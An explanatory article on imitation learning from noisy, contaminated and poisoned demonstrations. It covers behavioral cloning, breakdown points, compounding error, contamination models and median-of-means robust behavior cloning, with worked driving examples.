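# Imitation learning from corrupted and adversarial demonstrations

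## How machines learn from demonstrations, and why a few bad ones matter

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from recordings of someone doing the task. The recordings are called demonstrations, and whoever produced them is called the expert, even if that is another program or a large number of people writing on the internet. Engineers use imitation learning when a task is easier to demonstrate than to specify. For example, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) point out in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that it can be simple to demonstrate how to grasp an object but hard to write down a numerical score that would lead a robot to do so.

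The approach has long been used in driving. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016) describes a neural network that learned to follow lanes and roads from less than a hundred hours of human driving, with the driver's steering as the only training signal. The standard way of training language models, predicting the next fragment of a text, is also a form of imitation learning. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) treat it this way in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, with each fragment as an action.

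Imitation learning works best when the recordings are good. Real collections contain slips, recording faults, and sometimes entries that somebody planted to change what the system learns. Research on corrupted demonstrations studies which guarantees still hold for a learner when some of its data is wrong. Such guarantees are hard to obtain partly because standard training minimizes an average, which a single bad entry can move a long way. The system's actions also produce its future inputs, so an early error can spoil everything after it.

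### The vocabulary, with one car

A self-driving car that makes ten decisions a second makes 600 in a one-minute drive. The state, s, is what its cameras and speedometer register at a given moment. The action, a, is what the car does next, which in this simplified example is to steer left, hold straight or steer right. A policy, π, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state, so π(left | s) = 0.9 means that in state s the car steers left nine times in ten. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions, here 600 of each, and the horizon, H, is the number of steps in it.

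A reward is a number that scores the driving. One scheme gives one point if the car stays in its lane for the whole drive and zero otherwise. Another gives one point for every step the car spends in its lane. R is the largest total a trajectory can earn, which is 1 under the first scheme and 600 under the second. The learner never sees these scores, which are used only to judge the result.

Regret is the expert's expected total reward minus the learned policy's. If the expert stays in lane on 98 drives out of 100 and the learned policy does so on 90, the regret under the first scheme is 0.08. Because regret is measured against the expert rather than against perfect driving, a faithful copy of a mediocre driver has zero regret.

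### Copying actions, or inferring goals

Behavioral cloning (BC) is the simplest kind of imitation learning. It treats the demonstrations as N separate pairs of a state and the action taken there, and looks for the policy that predicts the actions best. In the form that Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, write out, it chooses from a set Π of candidate policies the one that minimizes

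(1/N) Σ −log π(a | s),

where the sum runs over all recorded pairs. With n trajectories of H steps each, N is n times H. The quantity −log π(a | s) is the log-loss on one record. With natural logarithms it is about 0.1 when the policy gave the recorded action a probability of 0.9, about 0.7 at a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 at 0.01. The policy with the lowest average is also the one under which the recorded actions were most likely, which is why statisticians know the procedure as maximum likelihood.

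Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the driver's goal as a reward function that would explain the recorded driving. That function might favor staying in lane and penalize hard braking. IRL then finds a policy that scores well under that function.

### Why averages are fragile

Suppose ten drivers take the same bend with steering angles of 7, 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 and 13 degrees. The mean is 10, and so is the median, the midpoint between the fifth and sixth values in order. If a sensor fault records the 7 as 1,013, the mean rises to 110.6 but the median rises only to 10.5. A larger error would raise the mean further, without limit, while the median would stay at 10.5.

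The breakdown point measures this difference. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, define it for a finite sample as the smallest fraction of entries that someone must replace to move the estimate without limit. For the mean of ten numbers it is 1/10, since one entry is enough. For the median of n numbers it is (n + 1)/2, rounded down, divided by n, or 5/10 here. Replacing only the four smallest angles with enormous values raises the median to 12.5, which is still inside the range of the original data, but replacing a fifth can move it arbitrarily far.

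Some authors instead define the breakdown point as the largest fraction of bad data an estimate can tolerate. Under this definition, used in the MIT lecture notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), the mean of the same ten numbers has a breakdown point of 0 and the median has one of 4/10. In large samples, both definitions give 0 for the mean and one half for the median.

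No sensible estimate of a typical value stays reliable once half the data is corrupted. If five of the angles lie near 10 and the other five near 1,010, there is no way to tell from the numbers which five are the originals. The lecture notes prove this limit for every estimate that shifts by a constant when that constant is added to every data point. This limit is why work on contaminated demonstrations generally assumes that the bad ones are a minority.

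The BC objective is also a mean, and the log-loss on a single record grows without bound as the policy's probability for the recorded action approaches zero. Suppose 99 of 100 records show the expert's action and one shows a wrong action, and a learner must choose between two policies. In every state, the precise policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.999999 and the wrong action 0.000001. The sloppy policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1.

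| Total log-loss | 99 good records | 1 bad record | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise policy | 0.0001 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Sloppy policy | 10.4 | 2.3 | 12.7 |

On the good records alone, the precise policy has a far lower loss, but when the bad record is included, BC picks the sloppy policy. Over a 600-step drive, the precise policy would depart from the expert in about six drives out of 10,000, while the sloppy one departs about 60 times in every drive. If the precise policy had given the wrong action a probability of exactly zero, its loss would have been infinite, no matter how many good records were added.

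The example depends on the learner having only two options. A learner that could choose any probability would have given the wrong action a probability of 0.01, matching the records, and the damage would have been no larger than the share of bad data. Real policies are usually networks that use the same parameters in every state, so they cannot always fit one odd record without changing what they do in other states.

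More data does not necessarily help either. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example with two imperfect policies. The first fails only in a single rare situation, where it gives the correct actions very low probability. The second handles that situation but errs a fifth of the time in a more common one. Minimizing the log-loss selects the second policy, and continues to do so as the data set grows. With a longer horizon, the situation where the second policy errs can be even more common and log-loss will still select that policy, because the first policy's rare failure adds a large loss at every step of the trajectory. This happens without any tampering because neither policy matches the data, and contamination easily creates the same mismatch.

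Experiments support the arithmetic. Liu and colleagues trained policies for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They kept the number of demonstrations fixed and corrupted a growing share of them, up to 20 percent. Plain behavioral cloning matched the expert on clean data, but its reward fell drastically as the corrupted share rose.

### How small mistakes grow

When a self-driving car steers wrongly, it changes the situation it has to handle next, whereas a spam filter's mistake on one message has no effect on the next message. The car may now be close to the edge of the road, at an angle unlike anything in the expert demonstrations. The policy then has no good basis for its next action, which is likely to be wrong as well. Researchers call this compounding error, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces reports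 of it back to 1988, about as far back as imitation learning itself.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested two versions of a driving policy by starting each near the edge of the road, where only a slow, careful turn would keep the car on it. The version trained by behavior cloning (BC) steered too little and drifted off, while the version that had practiced in simulation slowed down and returned to its lane. Logs of expert driving rarely contain situations that require this kind of recovery, but the second version had often met them in training.

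*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic account of how bad this can get. Suppose that, over a run of H steps, the policy errs with probability p per step in the states the expert visits. The first error may come at any step, and in the worst case every later step is wrong too. The expected number of wrong steps is then roughly pH²/2, and the paper's general bound is pH². For the car, with p at one in 10,000, there would be on average 0.06 wrong steps per drive if errors stayed isolated, and about 18 if they lasted to the end of the drive.

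DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) lets the learner drive, asks the expert what it should have done in the states it reached, adds the answers to the data and trains the learner again. If the expert could recover quickly from a slip, the harm from the learner's mistakes then grows in proportion to H rather than H². DAgger requires the expert to stay available during training.

Foster and colleagues showed that much of BC's apparent weakness at long tasks, which for many years was usually considered inherent, came from how earlier analyses counted errors. Counting wrong steps yields a bound on regret of about RH · log(|Π|/δ)/n, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. For BC with the log-loss and a deterministic expert, they prove a bound of 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n, which does not depend on H. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 drives,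 R = 1 and δ = 0.01, the new bound is about 0.015. The old one, ignoring constants, is about 1.1, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 1.

The improvement comes from analyzing whole drives. Regret is at most R times the probability that the copy and the expert disagree anywhere along a trajectory. A trajectory's log-loss is the sum of the losses of its steps, so minimizing it fits the distribution of entire trajectories. The share of drives containing any mistake then shrinks in proportion to 1/n. An analysis that bounds only the rate of wrong steps must assume the worst case, in which those steps are spread over as many drives as possible.

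This result requires clean demonstrations and a set Π that contains the expert's policy. The policies must also share parameters across steps, as neural networks normally do, because otherwise the result could depend on H again through the size of Π. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that the independence from the horizon disappears when the demonstrations contain random errors by the expert itself.

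It also matters whether actions are discrete or continuous. The car above had three actions to choose from, but a real steering wheel turns through a continuous range, so a copy almost never matches the expert exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can then grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the physical system damps disturbances by itself. They construct two systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations, where imitating the expert closely enough for one destabilizes the other. The result covers any smooth, deterministic copy, whatever algorithm produced it. Policies that commit to several actions at a time can avoid this exponential growth, and so can plain BC if the expert's trajectories are sufficiently spread out.

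### Measuring how far apart two drivers are

Judging the copy by whole trajectories requires a measure of how much its distribution of drives differs from the expert's. Two measures are most common. Total variation distance is half the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. It equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. Squared Hellinger distance is the sum, over all outcomes, of the squared difference between the square roots of the two probabilities.

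Two cases, each with two possible outcomes, show how a copy can differ from the expert. In the first, the expert never leaves the lane, and the copy leaves it on one drive in a hundred. In the second, the road forks, and the expert goes left on 50 percent of drives and the copy on 51 percent.

| | Total variation | Squared Hellinger, no ½ | Squared Hellinger, with ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves lane: 0 against 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |
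| Goes left: 0.50 against 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |

Total variation is the same in both cases, but squared Hellinger distance differs by a factor of 100, which reflects how many drives it takes to tell the two drivers apart. About a hundred drives will typically reveal a copy that sometimes does what the expert never does, but it takes something like 10,000 to notice a shift from 50 to 51 percent. Hellinger distance is therefore well suited to statements about how many demonstrations a learner needs.

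The last two columns are there because the definition varies between papers. Foster et al. and Rohatgi et al. use the plain sum, which runs from 0 to 2. Sriraman et al. multiply it by ½, so theirs runs from 0 to 1, and they call the squared quantity "Hellinger distance". Constants in theorems from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

Total variation relates more directly to reward. If a reward function has maximum R, the expected rewards of two policies differ by at most R times the total variation distance between their trajectory distributions. Rohatgi and colleagues note that some reward function attains this limit when each state includes the history so far, as in text generation.

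Total variation can also measure the effect of contamination on a data set. Suppose each drive has a one in a hundred chance of coming from somewhere other than the expert, in which case it may show anything. The collection then follows a distribution at most 0.01 from the expert's in total variation, so a learner that reproduced it perfectly would have a regret of at most 0.01R. BC does not have this guarantee, because a mixture of expert and arbitrary drives generally matches no policy in Π. BC then selects among imperfect fits by their log-loss, as it did with the precise policy and the sloppy one.

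## Random error, arbitrary contamination and deliberate attack

How much a learner can recover from flawed demonstrations depends on what can be assumed about the flaws. Demonstrator noise consists of errors that follow a random process, such as a driver steering the wrong way at 2 percent of steps. Under contamination, a fraction ε of the data can be anything. Poisoning is contamination by an attacker who wants to change what the learner does. A guarantee that holds for every contamination therefore also covers an attacker who controls the same fraction, whatever the attacker's goal. If the guarantee instead relies on a noise model, it covers poisoning only when the attack happens to resemble that noise.

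### Errors that follow a random process

Suppose a road forks and the only actions are left and right. The expert goes left, except on the 20 percent of visits when a coin flip decides. Half of the coin flips come up left, so the records show left 90 percent of the time. A learner that picks the most frequent action recovers the expert's choice. With only 11 records, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000, and with more records the risk quickly becomes negligible.

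Under independent action noise, a random action replaces the expert's with probability η at each step, regardless of other steps. The errors favor no particular action, so the expert's action remains the most common. Because the errors are independent, they average out over many records.

The noisy expert of Sriraman and colleagues is a more general version. At each step the expert follows the true policy π* with probability 1 − η and a noise policy ν otherwise:

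π_η(a | s) = (1 − η) · π*(a | s) + η · ν(a | s).

The noise policy can favor particular mistakes, such as drifting right when the sun is low, and it can change from one step to the next. The expert carries out the wrong action, which affects the states that follow. If a faulty sensor records the wrong action while the driver takes the right one, the error does not affect later states. The learner's performance is compared with that of π*, so the learner should not aim to reproduce the errors in the records.

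A learner that knows the contamination rate η and the noise distribution ν can subtract the noise. Suppose an expert goes left at a fork with unknown probability p, and fair coin flips replace 10 percent of the recorded choices. If 68 percent of the records show left, then 0.68 = 0.9p + 0.05, so the estimate of p is 0.70. Its margin of error is about 0.03 with 1,000 records and about 0.003 with 100,000. Over long drives, the same subtraction can require an enormous number of demonstrations, but in principle more data always helps.

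A learner that knows neither η nor ν may be unable to identify the expert. If 60 percent of the recorded actions in a state are left and the rest are right, the expert may always go left, with noise changing the action to right on 40 percent of visits, or always go right, with noise changing it to left on 60 percent. Sriraman and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the expert is deterministic and that the noise picks any given action with probability at most some small number ρ. The expert's action then makes up at least 1 − η of the records in a state, and each wrong action at most ηρ, so the expert's action is the most frequent whenever η(1 + ρ) is below 1.

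That condition can hold even with a great deal of noise. With 100 possible actions and noise that chooses evenly among them, ρ is 0.01 and η could be 0.9. The expert's action would appear in about 11 percent of the records and each wrong action in 0.9 percent. Sriraman and colleagues consider the assumption natural for typos and other minor slips when there are many possible actions, but it would poorly describe a habit that many drivers share.

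### Errors that depend on their cost

People are more likely to make a mistake when little depends on it. The standard way to express this is Boltzmann-rational choice, which Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use to describe many kinds of human feedback. A person giving a demonstration implicitly chooses one trajectory, ξ, from all those they could have produced. If r(ξ) is its total reward, the probability of choosing it is

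P(ξ | r) = exp(β · r(ξ)) / Σ exp(β · r(ξ′)),

where the sum runs over all the available trajectories. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly reward influences the choice. At β = 0 every trajectory is equally likely, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best one. Three possible drives show the effect.

| Drive | Reward | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best road | 10 | 33.3% | 44.0% | 73.1% |
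| Slightly slower road | 9 | 33.3% | 39.8% | 26.9% |
| Into the ditch | 0 | 33.3% | 16.2% | 0.003% |

At β = 1 the driver often takes the slower road but almost never ends up in the ditch. Under independent action noise, the probability of an error doesn't depend on how bad it is. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person settles for a reward that is, on average, within some margin of the best. They then take the maximum-entropy distribution, which assumes nothing further. A wider margin gives a lower β.

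The Boltzmann model lets the learner treat frequency as evidence of value. If 68 percent of the records at the fork are left turns, then β times the difference in reward between the two roads is log(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75. On this model, left is the better road, and each right turn is a mistake that loses little reward. From the same records, the coin-flip model led to the conclusion that the expert deliberately goes left 70 percent of the time. The records alone are not enough to determine which interpretation is correct.

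The formula depends only on β multiplied by the reward, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predicted behavior unchanged. A learner therefore cannot estimate β unless it already knows the size of some reward, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. The survey covers methods that train a system on people's judgments of its outputs, often by asking which of two is better. These methods rely on the same model of choice, and they usually treat β as one fixed number for the overall noisiness of the feedback, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). One variant in the survey combines both kinds of error by assuming that people follow the Boltzmann formula 90 percent of the time and otherwise answer completely at random.

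Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how inaccurate the Boltzmann assumption can be before a learner that relies on it reaches wrong conclusions. Provided that every action sometimes occurs, the learner still finds the right optimal policies if and only if the demonstrator takes the best actions most often in every state. If the learner must rank all policies correctly, it can be wrong only about β.

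Systematic mistakes violate even the weaker condition. A driver who plans only a few steps ahead may head for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far off to consider. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice then infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared learners that knew the demonstrator's type of irrationality with learners that always assumed Boltzmann choice, in small random decision problems and a simulated driving task. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality itself. Learners cannot generally avoid this problem by inferring the type of irrationality from the same demonstrations, since *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner generally cannot infer both a person's goals and the way that person errs.

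### Data that may be anything

In 1964 the statistician Peter Huber proposed a model that avoids describing the errors at all. Each data point comes from the distribution

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the distribution of clean data and Q is any distribution whatsoever. An adversary may choose Q with full knowledge of P and of the learning algorithm. The adversary cannot see the particular clean points in the sample, though, and cannot remove any of them. The number of bad points is also left to chance. At ε = 0.1, a collection of 1,000 demonstrations contains 100 bad ones on average, and usually between about 80 and 120.

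If the expert at the fork always goes left, this change of model makes little difference. Even if every bad record says right, 20 percent contamination leaves about 80 percent saying left, and the majority is still correct. The difference appears when the expert's own behavior varies. Suppose again that the expert goes left with unknown probability p, that 68 percent of a very large set of records show left, and that 10 percent of the records are bad. Let u be the share of bad records that say left. Then

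0.68 = 0.9p + 0.1u.

With coin flips, u was one half, but now it can be anything from 0 to 1. If all the bad records say left, p is 0.58/0.9, or 0.644. If none do, p is 0.68/0.9, or 0.756. Any value of p in this range could produce the same records. Collecting more records would estimate the 68 percent more precisely, but it wouldn't narrow the range.

*Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1992) proves that this interval is tight, meaning that no method can narrow it without further information. It concludes that reporting the interval makes more sense than reporting a single best estimate. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) applies the same reasoning to bell-shaped distributions. An adversary can make two such distributions with slightly different means identical by adding suitable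 outliers to each, so some error remains even with infinite data.

The interval is the same if the learner knows only that *at most* 10 percent of the records are bad, and it includes 0.68, the answer if none are. The learner therefore cannot tell from the records alone how much contamination there is, so the upper limit on ε has to come from elsewhere. Horowitz and Manski argue that all robust estimation depends on such a limit, even when its users do not state one. They quote a rule of thumb from a 1986 textbook by Hampel and colleagues that gross errors make up 1 to 10 percent of routine data.

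Diakonikolas and Kane focus on a more powerful adversary, in what they call the strong contamination model. The adversary inspects n clean points drawn from P, chooses up to εn of them, and replaces those with arbitrary points. The learner receives the altered set.

At the fork, such an adversary could have changed 10 percent of all records from left to right, in which case the expert's true share of left turns was 0.78, or from right to left, in which case it was 0.58. Horowitz and Manski obtain the same wider interval when they drop the assumption that errors occur independently of the clean values.

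| Assumption about the bad 10 percent | Possible values of p if 68 percent of records show left |
|---|---|
| Coin flips | 0.70 |
| Anything, added without seeing the clean records (Huber) | 0.644 to 0.756 |
| Anything, replacing records of the adversary's choice | 0.58 to 0.78 |

The ability to delete demonstrations matters most for rare situations. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drives show the driver recovering from the edge of the lane. With ε at 5 percent, Huber's adversary replaces randomly chosen drives, so about 48 of the recoveries survive. The stronger adversary can remove all 50, leaving no examples of how to get back into the lane.

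Several models lie in between. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) defines an oblivious adversary, which must decide which points to change, and how, before seeing any of them. Another common model allows any data distribution within ε of P in total variation distance. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) explains that this lets the adversary subtract probability as well as add it. The paper also notes that the best achievable accuracy usually shrinks at the same rate in all these models, which makes the strong model a convenient default. But *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* finds sharp differences between oblivious and adaptive adversaries when testing a hypothesis about a mean.

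The right model depends on the attacker's access. Someone who uploads recorded drives to a public collection can add data but cannot read or delete what others submit, so this case is close to Huber's model. An employee who can edit the stored files is closer to the strong contamination model.

### Why contamination must stay below one half

As with the steering angles, a learner cannot identify the genuine half of the data once half of it may be bad. If 500 drives go left at the fork and 500 go right, somebody may have planted either group, and more drives in the same proportion would not help. Definitions of contamination, including Liu and colleagues' definition for demonstrations, therefore require ε to be below one half.

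Contamination below one half can still prevent the learner from reaching a useful answer. When 68 percent of the records show left, Huber contamination of 32 percent is enough that the learner can no longer rule out p = 1, an expert who never goes right. At 36 percent, the lower end of the interval reaches one half, and the learner cannot tell which road the expert prefers. An adversary who can choose which records to replace can create the same ambiguity by replacing 18 percent of them.

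A small overall fraction of bad data can also be a majority in some states. In the example of 1,000 drives, Huber's adversary could use its 5 percent to plant 50 drives in which the car reaches the edge of the lane and steers off the road. About 48 genuine recoveries from the edge would remain, so the planted records would outnumber the genuine ones there, even though 95 percent of the collection is clean. A learner that takes a majority vote in each state would then learn to steer off the road.

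Outside information can break the symmetry. Sriraman and colleagues assumed that noise spreads over many actions, which let the expert's choice stand out with η as high as 0.9. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses differences in skill between contributors. It models each contributor's data as a mixture of the same two kinds of behavior, one good and one bad, in unknown proportions that vary from person to person. A classifier learns to predict which contributor produced each state-action pair. Pairs that are more typical of some contributors than of others reveal the two kinds of behavior.

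This separates the data into two groups but does not show which group is good. If 15 percent of one contributor's data is good and 5 percent of another's, swapping the two groups' labels changes those figures to 85 and 95 percent and fits the data equally well. Pan and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by asking an expert about a single example. On simulated control tasks where only 5 to 15 percent of each contributor's data was good, their method performed about as well as methods trained on the good data alone.

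The result shows that learning can succeed even when most of the data is bad, provided the bad data has a known structure. It does not carry over to contamination in general, because a contributor who may submit anything can invent a third kind of behavior, or imitate the good contributors in every situation but one.

### Counting actions, drives or contributors

The meaning of "2 percent of the data is bad" depends on the unit being counted. Liu and colleagues count state-action pairs, and their adversary may alter a fraction ε of them, wherever they occur. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, count whole episodes. They study reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards while it acts, and their adversary may change the rewards and next states at every step of up to a fraction ε of episodes. One of their examples is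 a chatbot talking to a hostile user, who can corrupt every step of that conversation but no other conversations.

If errors occur independently with probability η at each of H steps, the chance that a trajectory contains at least one is

1 − (1 − η)^H.

With η = 0.02 and H = 50, about 64 percent of trajectories (1 − 0.98^50) contain a wrong action, even though only one action in fifty is wrong. A method that tolerates arbitrary contamination of fewer than half the trajectories therefore offers no guarantee here.

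Longer trajectories widen the gap between the share of steps that are wrong and the share of trajectories that contain an error. Half of all trajectories with H steps contain an error once the per-step error rate η reaches about 0.69/H. That is 1.4 percent for 50 steps and 0.12 percent for the 600 steps of a one-minute drive. When η is 2 percent, practically every one-minute drive contains an error.

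The conversion requires independence. In 1,000 trajectories of 50 steps each, 2 percent of the actions is 1,000 actions, which can be spread across many trajectories or concentrated in a few.

| How 1,000 wrong actions fall | Trajectories that contain at least one |
|---|---|
| Packed into as few trajectories as possible | 20 (2%) |
| Independently at random | about 636 (64%) |
| One in each trajectory | 1,000 (100%) |

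An adversary who may alter 2 percent of the state-action pairs could concentrate the changes in a few trajectories or spread them across many, so a limit on bad pairs does little to limit the number of bad trajectories. A percentage limit on bad trajectories also applies to pairs if all trajectories have the same length, but not necessarily if their lengths differ. For example, if 90 drives last 50 steps each and 10 planted drives last 600 steps each, the planted drives make up 10 percent of the drives but 57 percent of the pairs.

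Counting pairs also has a weakness, because a noisy expert's wrong action takes the car to states that a clean expert might never have visited. Even if the expert acts perfectly from then on, the later pairs no longer follow the clean expert's distribution of states, which is what Liu and colleagues take as uncorrupted data. With η = 0.02 and H = 50, the same recordings are about 2 percent affected if one counts wrong actions, 38 percent if one counts all pairs at or after the first error in their trajectory, and 64 percent if one counts trajectories with any error.

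None of these figures is right for every purpose. If the errors are random slips, treating 64 percent of the trajectories as arbitrary throws away useful information, because an average trajectory contains one wrong action and 49 right ones. The trajectory count still matters, though, because the results of Sriraman and colleagues for learning from recordings alone deteriorate once η exceeds roughly 1/H, the rate at which a trajectory contains one error on average.

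When data comes from many people, it is often most realistic to model corruption by contributor. A careless driver is careless on many drives, and an attacker with one account controls everything it submits. Errors from one source are therefore not independent, and a few prolific contributors can supply a large share of the data. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) estimate how skilled each contributor is in each state, so that the learner can rely on one driver on highways and another in narrow streets. Their method outperformed the alternatives in 21 of 23 test settings, which included robot control and chess. However, as Pan and colleagues observe, it models poor behavior as uniformly random actions. It can therefore handle uneven skill, but a contributor who errs deliberately and consistently does not fit the model.

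### Other meanings of "adversarial"

In imitation learning, "adversarial" often refers to a training technique unrelated to bad data. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) lists adversarial imitation and behavioral cloning as the two main approaches to learning from recorded states and actions. The best-known adversarial imitation method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a discriminator to tell the expert's behavior from the policy's, and trains the policy to produce behavior that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

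*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which uses the same contest to recover a reward function. The system collects trajectories from its current policy and trains the discriminator to separate them from the demonstrations. It turns the discriminator's output D into a reward, log D − log(1 − D), which is high for behavior that looks like the expert's. It then improves the policy on that reward and repeats. "Robust" in the title means that the reward still works when the environment changes, for instance when the same action leads to a different state.

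Fu and colleagues assume that the demonstrations come from an optimal policy. If an attacker adds bad demonstrations, the discriminator learns to classify the behavior in them as expert, and the policy earns reward for copying it. An adversarial training method can therefore be as vulnerable to poisoning as any other method.

"Adversarial" can also describe an attack on the finished system. A change to a camera image that is too small for a person to notice can make a neural network choose the wrong action. *Adversarially Robust Imitation Learning* (Wang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2022) defends against this by training an agent and an adversary in turn. The adversary learns to disturb the agent's inputs so that the agent chooses badly, and the agent learns to match a live expert despite the disturbance. On simulated control tasks, these agents withstood both disturbed sensors and physical interference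 better than agents trained with other imitation methods. The attacker in this setting alters what the agent observes while it acts, but not the expert's answers that the agent learns from. If the attacker could corrupt those answers, the agent would learn to reproduce the wrong actions reliably.

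## Behavioral cloning with the median-of-means

A median is much harder to shift than the average that BC minimizes, but a median alone discards most of the information in the losses. The median-of-means (MOM) is a compromise that takes the median of averages over small batches. Liu and colleagues used it to build Robust Behavior Cloning (RBC), a version of BC that learns from recordings alone. They present it as the first such method with a theoretical guarantee against a constant fraction of arbitrary bad records, and they write that this robustness comes "at no cost of statistical estimation error". RBC is simple and did well in their simulations, but the claim about estimation error does not hold up.

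### Averages of small batches

Suppose a policy's log-losses on 12 records average 0.30. If someone alters two of the records, raising their losses to 9.0 and 13.8, the mean rises to 2.15. Computing the median-of-means (MOM) starts with shuffling the records and dividing them into six batches of two.

| Batch | Losses | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.4, 13.8 | 7.10 |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.3 | 0.25 |
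| 4 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 9.0, 0.2 | 4.60 |
| 6 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.35 |

The median is 0.375, the midpoint between the third and fourth averages in order, 0.35 and 0.40. Two bad records can spoil at most two of the six batches, so the median stays within the range of the clean batch averages, however extreme the bad losses are. With four batches of three, the two bad records could spoil half the batches, and the median could rise without limit.

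With batches of one, the MOM is the median, which would be 0.30 here. Averaging over larger batches is useful because losses are usually lopsided. A policy with a loss of 0 on 95 percent of records and 10 on the rest has a mean loss of 0.5 but a median of 0, so the median misses the large losses. With batches of 20, about 64 percent of batches contain at least one large loss, and the median batch average is 0.5. Larger batches therefore give a more faithful estimate of the mean, but they tolerate fewer bad records.

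Statisticians first valued the MOM for clean data that contains occasional extreme values. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) gives a short proof that it works. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single loss and b the batch size. Each batch average has at least a 75 percent chance of being within 2σ/√b of the true mean. The median can miss by more than that only if at least half the batches do, and with k batches the probability of this is at most e^(−k/8). For 800 losses in 80 batches of ten, the probability that the error exceeds 0.63σ is at most about 0.00005. If we assume only that σ is finite, the standard bound on the plain mean's error at the same confidence level is 5.2σ.

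Contamination adds an error that more data cannot remove. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (de Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) works out the size of this error for the median-of-means (MOM) under the strong contamination model. To keep most batches clean, the learner needs more than twice as many batches as there are bad records, so the batch size must stay below 1/(2ε), where ε is the fraction of bad records, no matter how much data there is.

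For example, at 1 percent contamination and with batches of 33, about 28 percent of the batches contain a bad record. If the adversary makes the averages of all those batches high, the overall median sits at about the 70th percentile of the clean batch averages. If the clean averages follow a bell curve, this is about 0.09σ above the true mean, whether there are ten thousand records or ten million.

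In general, de Juan and Mazuelas prove that the MOM's error levels off at around σ√ε, which is 0.1σ at 1 percent contamination, ignoring constants. No estimator can do better in the worst case if only a finite variance is assumed. When extreme values are as rare as in a bell curve, the best possible error is about 0.02σ. The trimmed mean, which limits the influence of the most extreme values, achieves this, but the MOM only gets to about 0.05σ because the median of lopsided batch averages differs from their mean. Log-losses, which cannot fall below zero but can be very large, are typically lopsided.

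### Why the learner needs a second policy

The obvious way to use the median-of-means in behavioral cloning is to choose the policy with the lowest median batch loss. Liu and colleagues report that this also gives robust results in practice, but their theory instead covers an objective that compares policies in pairs. An example with three batches shows the advantage of pairwise comparison.

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Median |
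|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of policy A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Loss of policy B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| B minus A | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Policy A has the lower median loss, but B has the lower mean and does better on two of the three batches. Batch 1 is easy for both policies and batch 3 is hard for both, so losses differ much more between batches than between policies. Subtracting one policy's loss from the other's on each batch removes the effect of batch difficulty, and the median difference then correctly favors B.

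With plain averages this would not matter, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Lecué and Lerasle (2017) emphasize in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* that medians do not have this property, and add that minimizing the median loss cannot reach the best possible rates of learning.

Lugosi and Mendelson (2016) had already turned such comparisons into a tournament in *Risk minimization by median-of-means tournaments*. The procedure compares every pair of candidates, and the winner of each comparison is the one that predicts better on most batches. Results between nearly equal candidates are unreliable, so the procedure also needs to test whether two candidates are too close to compare. Comparing every pair is impossible when there are very many candidates.

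Lecué and Lerasle replaced the tournament with a single optimization problem, and RBC applies the same idea to log-loss. If ℓ_j(π) is the average log-loss of policy π on batch j, RBC looks for the policy that solves

min over π of max over π′ of median over j of [ℓ_j(π) − ℓ_j(π′)].

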